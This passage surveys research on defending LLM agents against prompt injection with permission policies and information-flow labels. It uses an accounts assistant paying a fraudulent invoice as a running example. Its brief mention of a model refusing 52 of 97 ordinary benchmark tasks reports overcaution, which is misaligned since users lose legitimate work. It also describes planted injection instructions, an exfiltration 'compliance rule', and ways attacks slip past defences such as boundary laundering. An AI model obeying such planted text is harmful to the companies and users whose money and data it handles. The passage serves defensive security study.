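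Later work presents a more favorable view of designs that limit agents in this way. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) works through ten applications, from simple operating-system assistants to software engineering agents, and argues that suitable patterns can give meaningful protection without restricting an agent too much. How well such designs work depends largely on the task. Paying an invoice follows the same few steps each time, so the privileged model can plan it without reading the invoice. Planning how to handle an email that asks three questions and attaches a revised order would be difficult without reading it, because the right steps depend on what the email contains.

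### Limiting what the policy writer sees

A harness can let the planning model keep its full view and instead limit the view of the component that sets the model's permissions. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents such a system, called Conseca. It has a language model write a new policy for each task, because the same action may be right for one task and wrong for another, and nobody can write fixed rules in advance for every case.

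1. The developer decides which context to trust. In the prototype this includes the user's name, the date, known email addresses and the names of files and folders.
2. When a task arrives, the policy model receives the request, the trusted context, descriptions of the tools and some sample policies.
3. It writes a policy that states, for each operation, whether the agent may use it, which arguments are acceptable, and why.
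4. The agent begins work and may read anything, including untrusted content.
5. Before each action, ordinary code compares the proposed call with the policy. If the policy forbids it, the agent receives the stated reason and can try something else.

In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at work.com and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deletion because the task doesn't require it.

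Conseca could stop the assistant from paying the false invoice. If the developer includes the supplier register in the trusted context, the policy model can limit payments to the accounts listed there. Then, even if the assistant believes the invoice and requests the payment, the code will block it. For an assistant with such a narrow job, the company could write this rule once by hand. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that existing access controls may suit limited-purpose agents, and they designed Conseca for general-purpose agents that handle tasks nobody foresaw.

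They tested the prototype with Gemini 1.5 Pro on a Linux computer, using 20 file and email tasks. Over five trials, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes, since every task required writing something. Some tasks failed under Conseca because its policy blocked a step that the agent tried to take but didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it.

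The evidence on security is much thinner. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted one email, apparently from a colleague, asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to a certain address. The agent without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca's code blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The attack wasn't adapted to Conseca, so the result doesn't show how well the system would withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

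The exception points to a weakness in the design. When a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the policy model needs the email's contents, but reading them would expose it to injection. Without them, it must either forbid actions the user wants or permit actions an attacker could exploit. Trusting more context improves the policy but gives attackers another place to inject instructions. Zhou and Zhang likewise list trusted context as a key dependency of such methods. Even the prototype's choice of what to trust is questionable in an accounts department, because it includes file names. If the assistant saves an attachment under the name a stranger gave it, the stranger's words reach the policy model.

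Conseca also judges each action by itself. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that emails that are harmless one at a time can flood an inbox. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that a planning model under an attacker's influence could predict the policy and propose a series of permitted actions that together do harm. For example, the accounts assistant might pay a registered supplier 4,000 euros five times when the supplier is owed only 4,000 in total. The same paper objects that Conseca's guarantee assumes a safe policy model. The code enforces the policy exactly, including any mistakes.

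### What permitted documents reveal together

Even a correct filter can let a secret through if it checks one document at a time. Suppose the junior employee may read delivery notes and payment totals but not supplier contracts. A delivery note lists 400 steel brackets, and the matching payment was 12,000 euros. The assistant can work out that the company pays 30 euros per bracket, the figure the contract rules were meant to protect. A patient employee could do the same calculation, but the assistant could do it for every supplier in answer to a single question.

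Bagdasarian and colleagues found a small example of this problem. The model could guess the user's name, gender and ethnicity from an email address made up of a first name and a surname, even when the minimiser had removed those fields.

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that access control should shape information as well as allow or deny it. For example, a senior manager who asks for a summary of a financial report gets specific figures and client details, while a junior analyst gets an overview with sensitive figures left out and client names masked. This is more useful than a refusal, but the proposal is untested. Readers may also be able to infer what was withheld, since someone who knows a total and all but one of the amounts in it can subtract to find the last.

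The company could instead withhold payment totals once the assistant has read the delivery notes. The harness would need to record what the assistant has read, and someone would have to anticipate each dangerous combination and write a rule for it.

### Paying twice because of a missing credit note

Withholding information can also cause the harm. Suppose a company pays a supplier's invoice of 1,840 euros for a delivery. The supplier then mistakenly invoices the same delivery again under a new number, notices the error, and sends a credit note, which cancels the second charge. The company keeps credit notes with its dispute records, which the employee who uses the assistant is not allowed to open.

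On Friday the employee asks the assistant to pay the week's invoices. The search returns the second invoice and correctly leaves out the credit note. The purchase order matches, the account is in the register, the invoice number is new and the amount is below 5,000 euros. The assistant pays, so the company has paid twice for one delivery, even though there was no attacker and every control worked as intended.

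The other methods can lead to the same result. A minimiser might remove credit notes as unnecessary for paying invoices. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged model might request only an account number and an amount, and so receive no sign that another document cancels the invoice. Conseca leaves the credit note in view, so the assistant is more likely to take it into account. If the assistant doesn't, however, the policy won't stop the payment, because a credit note that arrived by email isn't trusted context.

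Bagdasarian and colleagues recognise that a minimiser may withhold something relevant, and the loss of utility in their tests measures how often it did. But they tested single questions, where a missing fact leads to a refusal or a wrong answer, and didn't test whether a missing fact leads an agent to take a harmful action. Referring the matter to the user helps only if something prompts the agent to ask. A restaurant that wants a phone number will request it, but the assistant can make the second payment without any sign that a document is missing.

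The harness could provide that sign by noting in the context that it has withheld a document about this supplier. The assistant could then hold the payment and refer it to someone with wider access. Alternatively, the payment service could read the credit notes itself and refuse any payment above what the company still owes. The model would never see the dispute records, and the refusal wouldn't depend on its judgement. Either remedy would reveal a little of what the filter was protecting, because the employee could infer that a dispute record exists, though not what is in it.

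## Can an agent's permissions change with what it has read?

The permissions described so far stay fixed while the agent works. The accounts assistant may still pay up to 5,000 euros after it opens a stranger's email. Even Conseca, which writes a new policy for each task, writes it before the agent starts reading. A harness could instead track what has entered the context and withdraw permissions accordingly. It could refuse payments once the assistant has read an outsider's text, and refuse emails to a supplier once the assistant has read a competitor's prices. This method, called information-flow control, is about fifty years old.

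### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the labels along when a program copies or combines the data, and checks them before the program releases the data or acts on it. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave it its usual mathematical form. In a lattice, some labels are more restrictive than others, and any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data may move only to a label at least as restrictive as its current one. For example, a program may copy public data into a secret report but not secret data into a public one.

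Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents. Their simplest integrity lattice has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Joining them gives U, so a text made from a purchase order and a stranger's email is untrusted. For confidentiality, a label can list the people who may read the data. Two such lists combine by intersection, because a summary of two documents should go only to people who may read both. With integrity i and a set of readers R, labels combine as

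(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where ⊔ is the join. An integrity label can also list everyone who might have written the data. Lists of writers combine by union, since anyone who could alter either source could influence the result.

The context has a label too. It usually starts out trusted and readable by anyone, and each new input updates it:

new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the input

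In operating-system security, the low-water-mark rule protects integrity by changing a program's permissions based on what it has read. A program that reads data less trusted than itself drops to that data's level of trust and can no longer change anything above that level.

The model's output takes on the label of the whole context. This is cautious, since a given output may owe nothing to the stranger's email, but nobody can yet reliably trace which parts of a context influenced it. A tool call that the model requests therefore carries the context's label, and the harness checks that label before it runs the tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic checks. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires that the call and all its arguments be trusted. A call that sends information out requires that everyone who will receive it be a permitted reader. For a payment, and for an email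 to a set of recipients Q, the conditions are

pay: i = T

email: Q ⊆ R

The condition on readers doesn't stop an injected instruction from triggering an email, but the email can go only to people who are allowed to read everything in the agent's context.

### The accounts assistant in five steps

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to check an invoice from Supplier A, pay it if it is correct, and find out whether Supplier B would have been cheaper. The company applies the two conditions above and lets the assistant look up records at any time. The table shows the context's label after each input.

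| Step | Input read | Integrity label | Permitted readers | Actions still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's request | Trusted | Anyone | Pay; email anyone |
| 2 | Supplier A's entry in the register | Trusted | Accounts, purchasing, Supplier A | Pay; email any of these |
| 3 | The purchase order sent to Supplier A | Trusted | Accounts, Supplier A | Pay; email either |
| 4 | Supplier A's invoice, from the mailbox | Untrusted | Accounts, Supplier A | Email either; payment blocked |
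| 5 | Supplier B's price list | Untrusted | Accounts | Email accounts only; payment blocked |

The list of permitted readers shrinks at step 3 because only accounts, the warehouse and Supplier A may read the purchase order, which excludes purchasing. At step 5, Supplier A is removed because it may not see Supplier B's prices. The assistant therefore has to email any question for Supplier A before it opens the price list.

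Payment becomes blocked at step 4. This stops the assistant from paying the false invoice for 4,000 euros, even if the model treats it as genuine. It also stops the assistant from paying honest invoices, because the label records only where a text came from, not whether it is true. An assistant that has to read invoices before paying them can therefore never use its permission to pay. The company could have an employee approve each payment, but then the assistant would save much less work.

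### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called Fides to avoid this dead end. Fides compares the label of each tool result with the label of the context. If adding the result would make the context's label more restrictive, Fides stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the model can read the trusted parts of an email record while the body stays hidden. Willison's Dual LLM pattern, by contrast, hides everything from an untrusted source, whether or not it would change the label.

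The planning model can get information from a variable in two ways. It can inspect the variable, which puts the text into the context and tightens the context's label. It can also send a question about the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and Fides stores the answer in a new variable. The planning model can limit that answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list.

Fides includes this limit in the label. Its order of types is

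yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

because free text can carry an unlimited amount of information, including an injected instruction, while a yes or no carries one bit. A company can decide that one bit from an untrusted source may enter the context without blocking later actions. Security researchers call such an authorised exception endorsement when it lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification when it releases restricted data.

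With Fides, the assistant could handle the invoice as follows:

1. It opens the newest email. Fides hides the body in a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether the email contains an invoice for an open order, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. It inspects the answer, which is yes.
4. It has the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount into two more variables.
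5. It requests a payment with those variables as arguments, and Fides fills in the values.

The decision to pay now depends on the employee's request and one bit from the invoice, but both arguments to the payment call are untrusted. Fides blocks the payment again if the policy requires trusted arguments, but the fraudster gets the money if the policy checks only how the model came to request the call. A payment needs separate conditions for individual arguments, which Fides can also set.

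### Planning before reading

CaMeL, from Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), has the model make the whole plan before anything untrusted arrives. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

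```
invoice = open_newest_invoice()
details = ask_quarantined_model("Find account and amount", invoice)
pay(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records each value's provenance, meaning which sources the value came from and which other values it depended on. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the provenance of the arguments against a security policy. Here it would find that the account number came from an outsider's email and, under a suitable policy, would refuse the call or ask the employee.

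Peters-Gill and colleagues separate two kinds of protection in this design. The first, control-flow integrity, prevents an instruction in the invoice from adding a step to the plan, as the Dual LLM pattern also does. It works without data policies, but only they can stop the program from paying the false account.

Because CaMeL plans in advance, developers have to document exactly what each tool returns. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result and work out its structure, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for a result it has never seen.

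The protection also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL runs a restricted form of Python that still has features that make information flow hard to analyse, such as exceptions that redirect the program. It recommends using a language designed for security instead. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a weakness in how CaMeL recovers from errors. When a program fails, the planner uses the error message to write another one. The message may depend on untrusted data, but the new program starts with clean labels. CaMeL censors the messages to limit this, but without a formal guarantee. The paper also reports errors in how CaMeL's interpreter passes labels from one value to the next.

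### What the tests measured

Researchers have tested both systems mainly on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service, with 97 ordinary tasks and about 35 attacker goals. Each test pairs a task with an attacker goal from the same environment and hides an injection in data that a tool returns. Code then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

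Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o against an attacker who knows the names of the tools. The table shows successful injections and, in the remaining columns, the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
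| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with label checks off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Fides with label checks on | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Label checks alone stop the attacks, but hiding text as well lets the agent complete more tasks. With GPT-4o, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks across the four environments. Adding label checks reduced this to 42 percent, while Fides, which also hides text, completed 50 percent. With the more capable o1 model, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Costa and colleagues call the loss of utility modest, which seems inconsistent with the GPT-4o figures.

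The problem is clearest in banking, where many tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, much as it would to pay an invoice. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so Fides blocks the transfer the user wanted.

The zeros in the table also need qualifying. With the checks on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks on Fides, which Costa and colleagues removed from the count after examining each case. AgentDojo has no labels, so they added their own and marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore fit the attacks in advance. In one banking task, the user wants a new password if there has been a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the subject lines but treated the amounts as trusted, although the sender of a payment chooses both. The agent changed the password because one amount was large.

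*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that an agent using CaMeL with its policies on completed 37.5 percent of the banking tasks. With the policies off, it completed about twice as many, but some injections succeeded. The paper's own system, Randori, matched the higher completion rate with policies on, and only 2 of 1,296 runs under attack went wrong. Small models struggle with CaMeL in particular. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for three of the AgentDojo environments, found that GPT-4o-mini completed 26.3 percent of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 66.7 percent with no defense. GPT-5.4-mini with CaMeL completed 52.6 percent, and 1.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

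Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models in a version of AgentDojo that splits each environment's tools among two to four specialised agents under a coordinating agent. They set no data policies, so their results measure only the protection from planning in advance. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with labels kept between agents |
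|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked in the same way, which a separate demonstration with GPT-5.2 illustrates. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never saw this text, but its program pasted the summary containing it into a request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user, so the planted instruction counted as trusted, and the agent sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.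 Their remedy is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool.

CaMeL reduces task completion less when models are stronger. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks for coordinated agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest. Separating the channels lowered it by a further 3.2 points across the five models and 0.85 points for the two strongest.

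AgentDojo is becoming less useful for comparing such systems. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks which adapt to the model may still succeed. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even without an injection, perhaps because they resembled a security test. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a flaw in the benchmark's design. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the injection overwrites the bill, so the agent can't complete the task however well it resists the attack.

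### When labels can only tighten

A join never makes a label less restrictive. Over a long task, an agent therefore keeps losing permissions and never regains them, as the accounts assistant did between steps 2 and 5. This loss of permissions is the main objection to information-flow control for agents, and the 20 percent completion rate on Slack tasks shows that it is serious. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists sound rules for relaxing labels as something the field still lacks.

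Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, work out how far the process can go. With a set of possible readers U and a chain of trust levels T, the label can tighten at most

|U| + |T| − 1

times. For four groups of readers and two levels of trust, that makes five. They also prove that no further reading can lift a block that comes from the context's integrity or its permitted readers. However many trusted records the assistant consults after the invoice, it still can't pay.

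APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) keeps the strict rule for combining labels and adds ways around a block. Before a tool call, it works out what label the context would have afterwards. A check of only the current label would allow a tool to fetch a confidential ledger and email it in a single call, because the ledger isn't in the context yet. After the call, APPA checks again before the model sees the result, in case the tool returned something unexpected.

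If opening the invoice would make the context untrusted, the assistant can open it in a branch, a temporary copy of the conversation:

1. The main agent sets a form for the answer. It might ask for a supplier from the register's list, an order number within a fixed range, and an amount of up to 5,000 euros. APPA allows no free text in the form.
2. The branch starts with the main agent's label. If it started with a clean one, it could send out confidential data that the main agent had already read.
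3. The branch reads the invoice, becomes untrusted and fills in the form.
4. APPA checks that the answer fits the form, passes it to the main agent and discards the branch's conversation.
5. The main agent looks up the supplier's account in the register and requests the payment.

The form has no field for an account number, so the fraudster's account number never reaches the main agent. The invoice can still supply a wrong amount or name the wrong supplier, because APPA checks the answer's format and not whether it is true. APPA also still blocks the payment unless the company explicitly decides to trust values from such a form. Discarding a branch doesn't undo anything the branch did outside the conversation, such as sending an email.

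When APPA blocks a call, it lists the permitted remedies. These may include completing a missing step first or running the data through an approved transformation, such as one that removes confidential details. An authority can also permit the call. Depending on the company's rules, the authority could be an employee, a fixed rule or another model. The permission covers that exact call once, with the same amount and recipient, and doesn't change the context's label.

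Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks involving poisoned memory, hijacked agents and data theft. Bench-Corp, which they wrote themselves, has 20 long office workflows. In half the runs, the prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in documents.

| | AgentThreatBench | Bench-Corp |
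|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with APPA | 64.2–76.7% | 87–91% |
| Successful attacks on APPA | 0 of 720 | 0 of 600 |
| Tasks completed with Fides's mechanisms | 24.2–74.2% | 36–46% |
| Attack success with Fides's mechanisms | 0–30.8% | 26–35% |

The evaluation left out AgentDojo because current models already resist its attacks, and because its tasks end too soon after the agent reads the untrusted text to show whether the agent can still work afterwards.

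The comparison with Fides is weaker than it looks, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the Fides policies themselves and those policies didn't cover several of the restrictions that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. On AgentThreatBench, both Fides versions completed more tasks than APPA with DeepSeek, though they also let some attacks through. Removing parts of APPA was a more informative test. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, completion fell to 35.0 percent without the lists of remedies and to 56.5 percent without branches, but still no attack succeeded. This supports the claim that an agent can keep strict labels and still complete tasks, provided it has approved ways to recover. However, the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, and no attacker adapted to APPA.

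### Influence without copying

Suppose a dishonest supplier sends an invoice for a delivery that never took place and cites a real order. The assistant takes the account from the register and the amount from the purchase order, both of which are trusted. Nothing from the invoice appears in the payment, but the assistant wouldn't have paid without it. If the harness records only where the account and the amount came from, the payment looks safe.

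The basic label rule covers this case, because once the invoice is in the context, every later call is untrusted, whatever its arguments contain. The protection is incomplete when a system relaxes the rule so that the agent can work. Fides can let through a yes or no. CaMeL's program may contain a condition, such as paying only if the email is a valid invoice, and the untrusted email then determines which branch the program takes. APPA can accept a form as trusted. Each system limits the attacker to outcomes that someone prepared in advance, but the dishonest supplier can still succeed by getting a single "yes".

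Confidentiality has a similar gap. Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. In simplified form, it requires that

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are two states of the company's data that look the same to an outsider, g is the effect of the steps the agent took, and =ₗ means "looks the same to the outsider". The property doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from which steps the agent took. If the assistant queries an invoice only when the price is above a secret limit, a supplier who receives no query learns something about the limit. A stricter property, noninterference, would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues reject it as impractical because an agent could then take almost no visible action after reading confidential data. *The LLMbda Calculus* does prove noninterference theorems for its own interpreter.

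A system could also try to detect whether a text influenced a decision. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) define an untrusted text as influencing a tool call if replacing the text with something neutral would change or prevent the call. In one of their examples, a planted search result states that a compliance rule requires sending all findings to a certain website before running any code. The agent would normally run code next, but it calls the tool that sends data out instead.

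NeuroTaint examines the agent's log after the agent has finished. It first looks for copied text, close paraphrases and partial matches between the untrusted source and the arguments of a sensitive call. If it finds none, it gives another language model the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text and asks whether the agent would still have made the call.

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios are designed so that untrusted content reaches or influences a sensitive call. They compared NeuroTaint with Fides, using GPT-4.1 mini to run the agents.

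| | NeuroTaint | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Share of warnings that were correct | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Share of all real flows found | 93.5% | 54.0% |
| Flows found among the 40 that changed only a decision | 37 | 17 |

These figures are weak evidence of how well Fides protects an agent. Fides blocks actions that untrusted text could have influenced and doesn't check whether it did, so a test of detection counts a block as a mistake when the text had no influence. In the comparison, Fides raised no warnings in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may be due to how the researchers connected it. The scoring is also based on what should happen in a scenario, even if the agent behaves differently. With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agents, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell to 54.7 percent, probably in part because the model often refused before any flow took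 place. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL had passed peer review but NeuroTaint and Fides had not.

NeuroTaint can help a company find out afterwards why its assistant made a payment. Using its verdicts to relax labels would be risky, because it missed 13 of 200 flows in fixed scenarios and an attacker could look for others it misses. Costa and colleagues mention a safer approach by Siddiqui and colleagues. It estimates which inputs mattered to an answer, then has the model answer again with only those inputs in the context. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model produced it without the other inputs.

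### What the labels have to get right

All of these guarantees are conditional on correct labels, though each system relies on different ones.

| System | What it promises | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fides | No consequential call and no release of data against the policy | The label on each field, and the assumption that user requests and tool descriptions are trusted |
| CaMeL | No steps outside the plan, and no call against the data policy | The boundary between the user's request and outside data, the policy, and the interpreter's record of dependencies |
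| APPA | No call against the policy unless an authority permits that exact call | The description of each tool's data and effects, and every rule that lets untrusted data become trusted |
| NeuroTaint | No guarantee, only a report afterwards | The list of untrusted sources and sensitive calls |

Some labels are easy to assign. A mail server can often verify which domain an email came from, and the sender and recipients form a first list of permitted readers. But Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have shared the email more widely. Verifying the domain also doesn't show that the content is true, since a fraudster may have taken over the supplier's mailbox.

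The user's request is another weak point, because Fides and CaMeL normally treat it as fully trusted. An employee who pastes a supplier's email into the request and writes "please deal with this" gives the supplier's text the employee's label, much as the coordinating agent did in boundary laundering.

Tools without labels force a choice between safety and convenience. APPA marks their results as unknown and lets the agent continue until a sensitive call depends on them. It then blocks the call unless an approved rule determines the label. Costa and colleagues mention that a company might instead upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector passes it. The guarantee would then be no stronger than the detector, and adaptive attackers defeat detectors most of the time.

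The supplier register matters most for the accounts assistant, because every safe way to make a payment takes the account number from it. If a fraudster has persuaded an employee to change a supplier's bank details in the register, the false number carries a trusted label. Fides, CaMeL and APPA would all let the payment through, and NeuroTaint would find no untrusted source to report.

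## Which source of information may decide which part of an action?

A payment has several parts, and the company doesn't need to trust their sources equally. The account number should come from the supplier register. The payment reference can come from the invoice, because the supplier chose it to recognise the payment in its own books. A rule that puts one label on the whole call can't treat the two differently.

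*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) makes this point with a tool that sends a message to a recipient. In the legitimate case, the user chooses the recipient and the body comes from an outside document. In the attack, the outside document determines both. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, the call's label is

legitimate message: T ⊔ U = U

attack: U ⊔ U = U

The legitimate message and the attack have the same label, so a rule based on the label must either block both or allow both. For the accounts assistant, the company would have to trust the invoice for everything or block every payment that quotes the invoice's reference. Fides can already set separate conditions for individual arguments, but someone still has to work out which source should decide which argument.

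### Progent: rules about values, with approval for wider permissions

A simpler approach ignores where values come from and checks only the values themselves. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, developed it further than the fixed argument rules described so far. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments. Code applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. As in Conseca, a language model writes the policy for each task. Progent's model also revises the policy while the agent works, as in this example:

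1. A user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes adding the tools for this. The change widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy model restricts Slack messages to that name. This narrows the policy and takes effect at once.
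4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the policy model is fooled and proposes to allow this, the change widens the policy, and the approver can refuse it.

An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect without approval only if

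A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Replacing one permitted account with another therefore needs approval, because the new account wasn't in the old set.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without a defence and 2.5 percent with the first policy left unchanged. With revisions allowed, the rate was 1.0 percent, even though the researchers automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. Only 6 percent of the revisions needed approval. Three kinds of attack meant to manipulate the revisions raised the success rate only slightly.

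*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that hostile tool results may cause Progent to relax its limits. The approval step largely addresses this objection if the approver pays attention.

A narrower policy can also be wrong. Suppose the first policy lets the assistant pay any account up to 5,000 euros, and the assistant opens the false invoice before it consults the register. The policy model might then restrict payments to the fraudster's account. This restriction allows no new calls, so it takes effect without approval, and the assistant can then pay only the fraudster. In the Slack example, the recipient also came from a tool result, though that result happened to be reliable. The solver checks whether permissions grow, but not whether the source of a restriction should be allowed to choose the value.

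### IntentCap: one owner for each field

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) adds that missing check. In its example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files, save them as spreadsheets, and report the result as an entry in a named repository, a shared folder for a software project. One PDF contains hidden instructions to use the attacker's repository instead. A list of permitted tools doesn't prevent this, because the agent needs the reporting tool in either case. The agent can also choose the wrong repository by accident if the model mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

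Their system, IntentCap, divides everything the agent reads into four sources. Each field of an action belongs to exactly one of them.

| Source | What it may decide | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Goal, selected objects, destinations and approvals | The two PDFs and the repository |
| Workflow instructions | Procedure | Extract, save, report |
| Tool descriptions | Available calls and the scope of credentials | The tool that creates the entry |
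| Runtime environment, meaning tool results and files | Observed values | The figures in the tables |

Before each action, the system works as follows:

1. Code labels each input according to where it entered. User messages count as the user's request, and tool results count as runtime environment.
2. A language model proposes a lease, a short-lived permission for one specific operation with its arguments, a budget and an expiry date. For the repository, it has to point to the passage in the user's request that names it.
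3. A deterministic checker, which is ordinary code, confirms that each field comes from its owner and that the lease stays within what the user authorised. A lease can narrow the user's authority but never widen it.
4. The tool runs, and the lease expires after its first use.

The hidden text in the PDF fails at step 3 because no passage in the user's request names the attacker's repository. IntentCap also addresses a weakness of Fides and CaMeL, which trust whatever a user pastes into a request. If a text's source is unclear, IntentCap doesn't let that text fill any field that carries authority.

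The evaluation replayed recorded events through the checker. Across 3,746 security-sensitive events from AgentDojo and three other benchmarks, the checker accepted no unsafe action. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks on legitimate actions. To test whether the distinctions between sources mattered, Zheng and colleagues then merged all four sources into one trusted context. The checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, or 94 percent. Merging only two sources still led to errors on 43 to 50 percent.

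They also wrote seven workflows with several steps each. Rules that checked values but not field ownership wrongly accepted all seven. Several independent guards, each holding part of the state, wrongly accepted five. This result is relevant to whether context controls and action permissions should be built as one system.

Zheng and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. A replay shows that the checker applies its rules to events that already carry labels, but not how a live agent responds to a refusal or whether an attacker could cause events to be mislabeled. The researchers left live attack success, delays and attacks adapted to IntentCap for future work. The 94 percent figure is also less surprising if many of the denied events were attempts by one source to fill another's field, because a checker that doesn't track sources can't detect them. The system's own designers wrote the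 seven workflows, so the results can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

The four sources are also too broad for the accounts assistant. IntentCap puts the register entry and the invoice in the same class because both arrive as tool results. The employee would therefore have to name the account or authorise a rule for finding it, such as "the account in the register". Zheng and colleagues allow such user-authorised selectors but say little about them.

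### Context-to-Execution Integrity: correct fields are not enough

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, sorts inputs by who can write to them. The system, CXI for short, could treat the register as trusted state and the invoice as "writable context", even though both come from tools. Its central rule concerns protected fields, which are those that select or authorise an external effect or set its details:

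W ↛ X unless W → D → X

Here W is writable context, X is a protected field, and D is a typed release, which is a value that trusted code has extracted, checked and approved for one field. For example, an error log can identify the file that a coding agent needs to repair. Trusted code checks that the path lies inside the project and releases it for the file field only. The log can't also determine which tool the agent uses or mark the change as approved. If the log contains the word "approved", the agent may quote that word in a comment, but CXI rejects it in the approval field.

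CXI counts influence as well as copying. A tool's name may come from a trusted list, but if an outsider's text led the model to choose that tool, the choice counts as the outsider's. Three kinds of authority must then cover the same action, m:

Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) and Effects(m) and Invoke(m)

The first condition is the rule for protected fields. The second, exact-effect authorisation, applies to content that the receiving system will interpret, such as program code or a database command. A code change often has to depend on a bug report that an outsider wrote, so CXI works out exactly which files would change and how, and authorises that result for one version of the repository. Applying the same change to another version requires a new authorisation.

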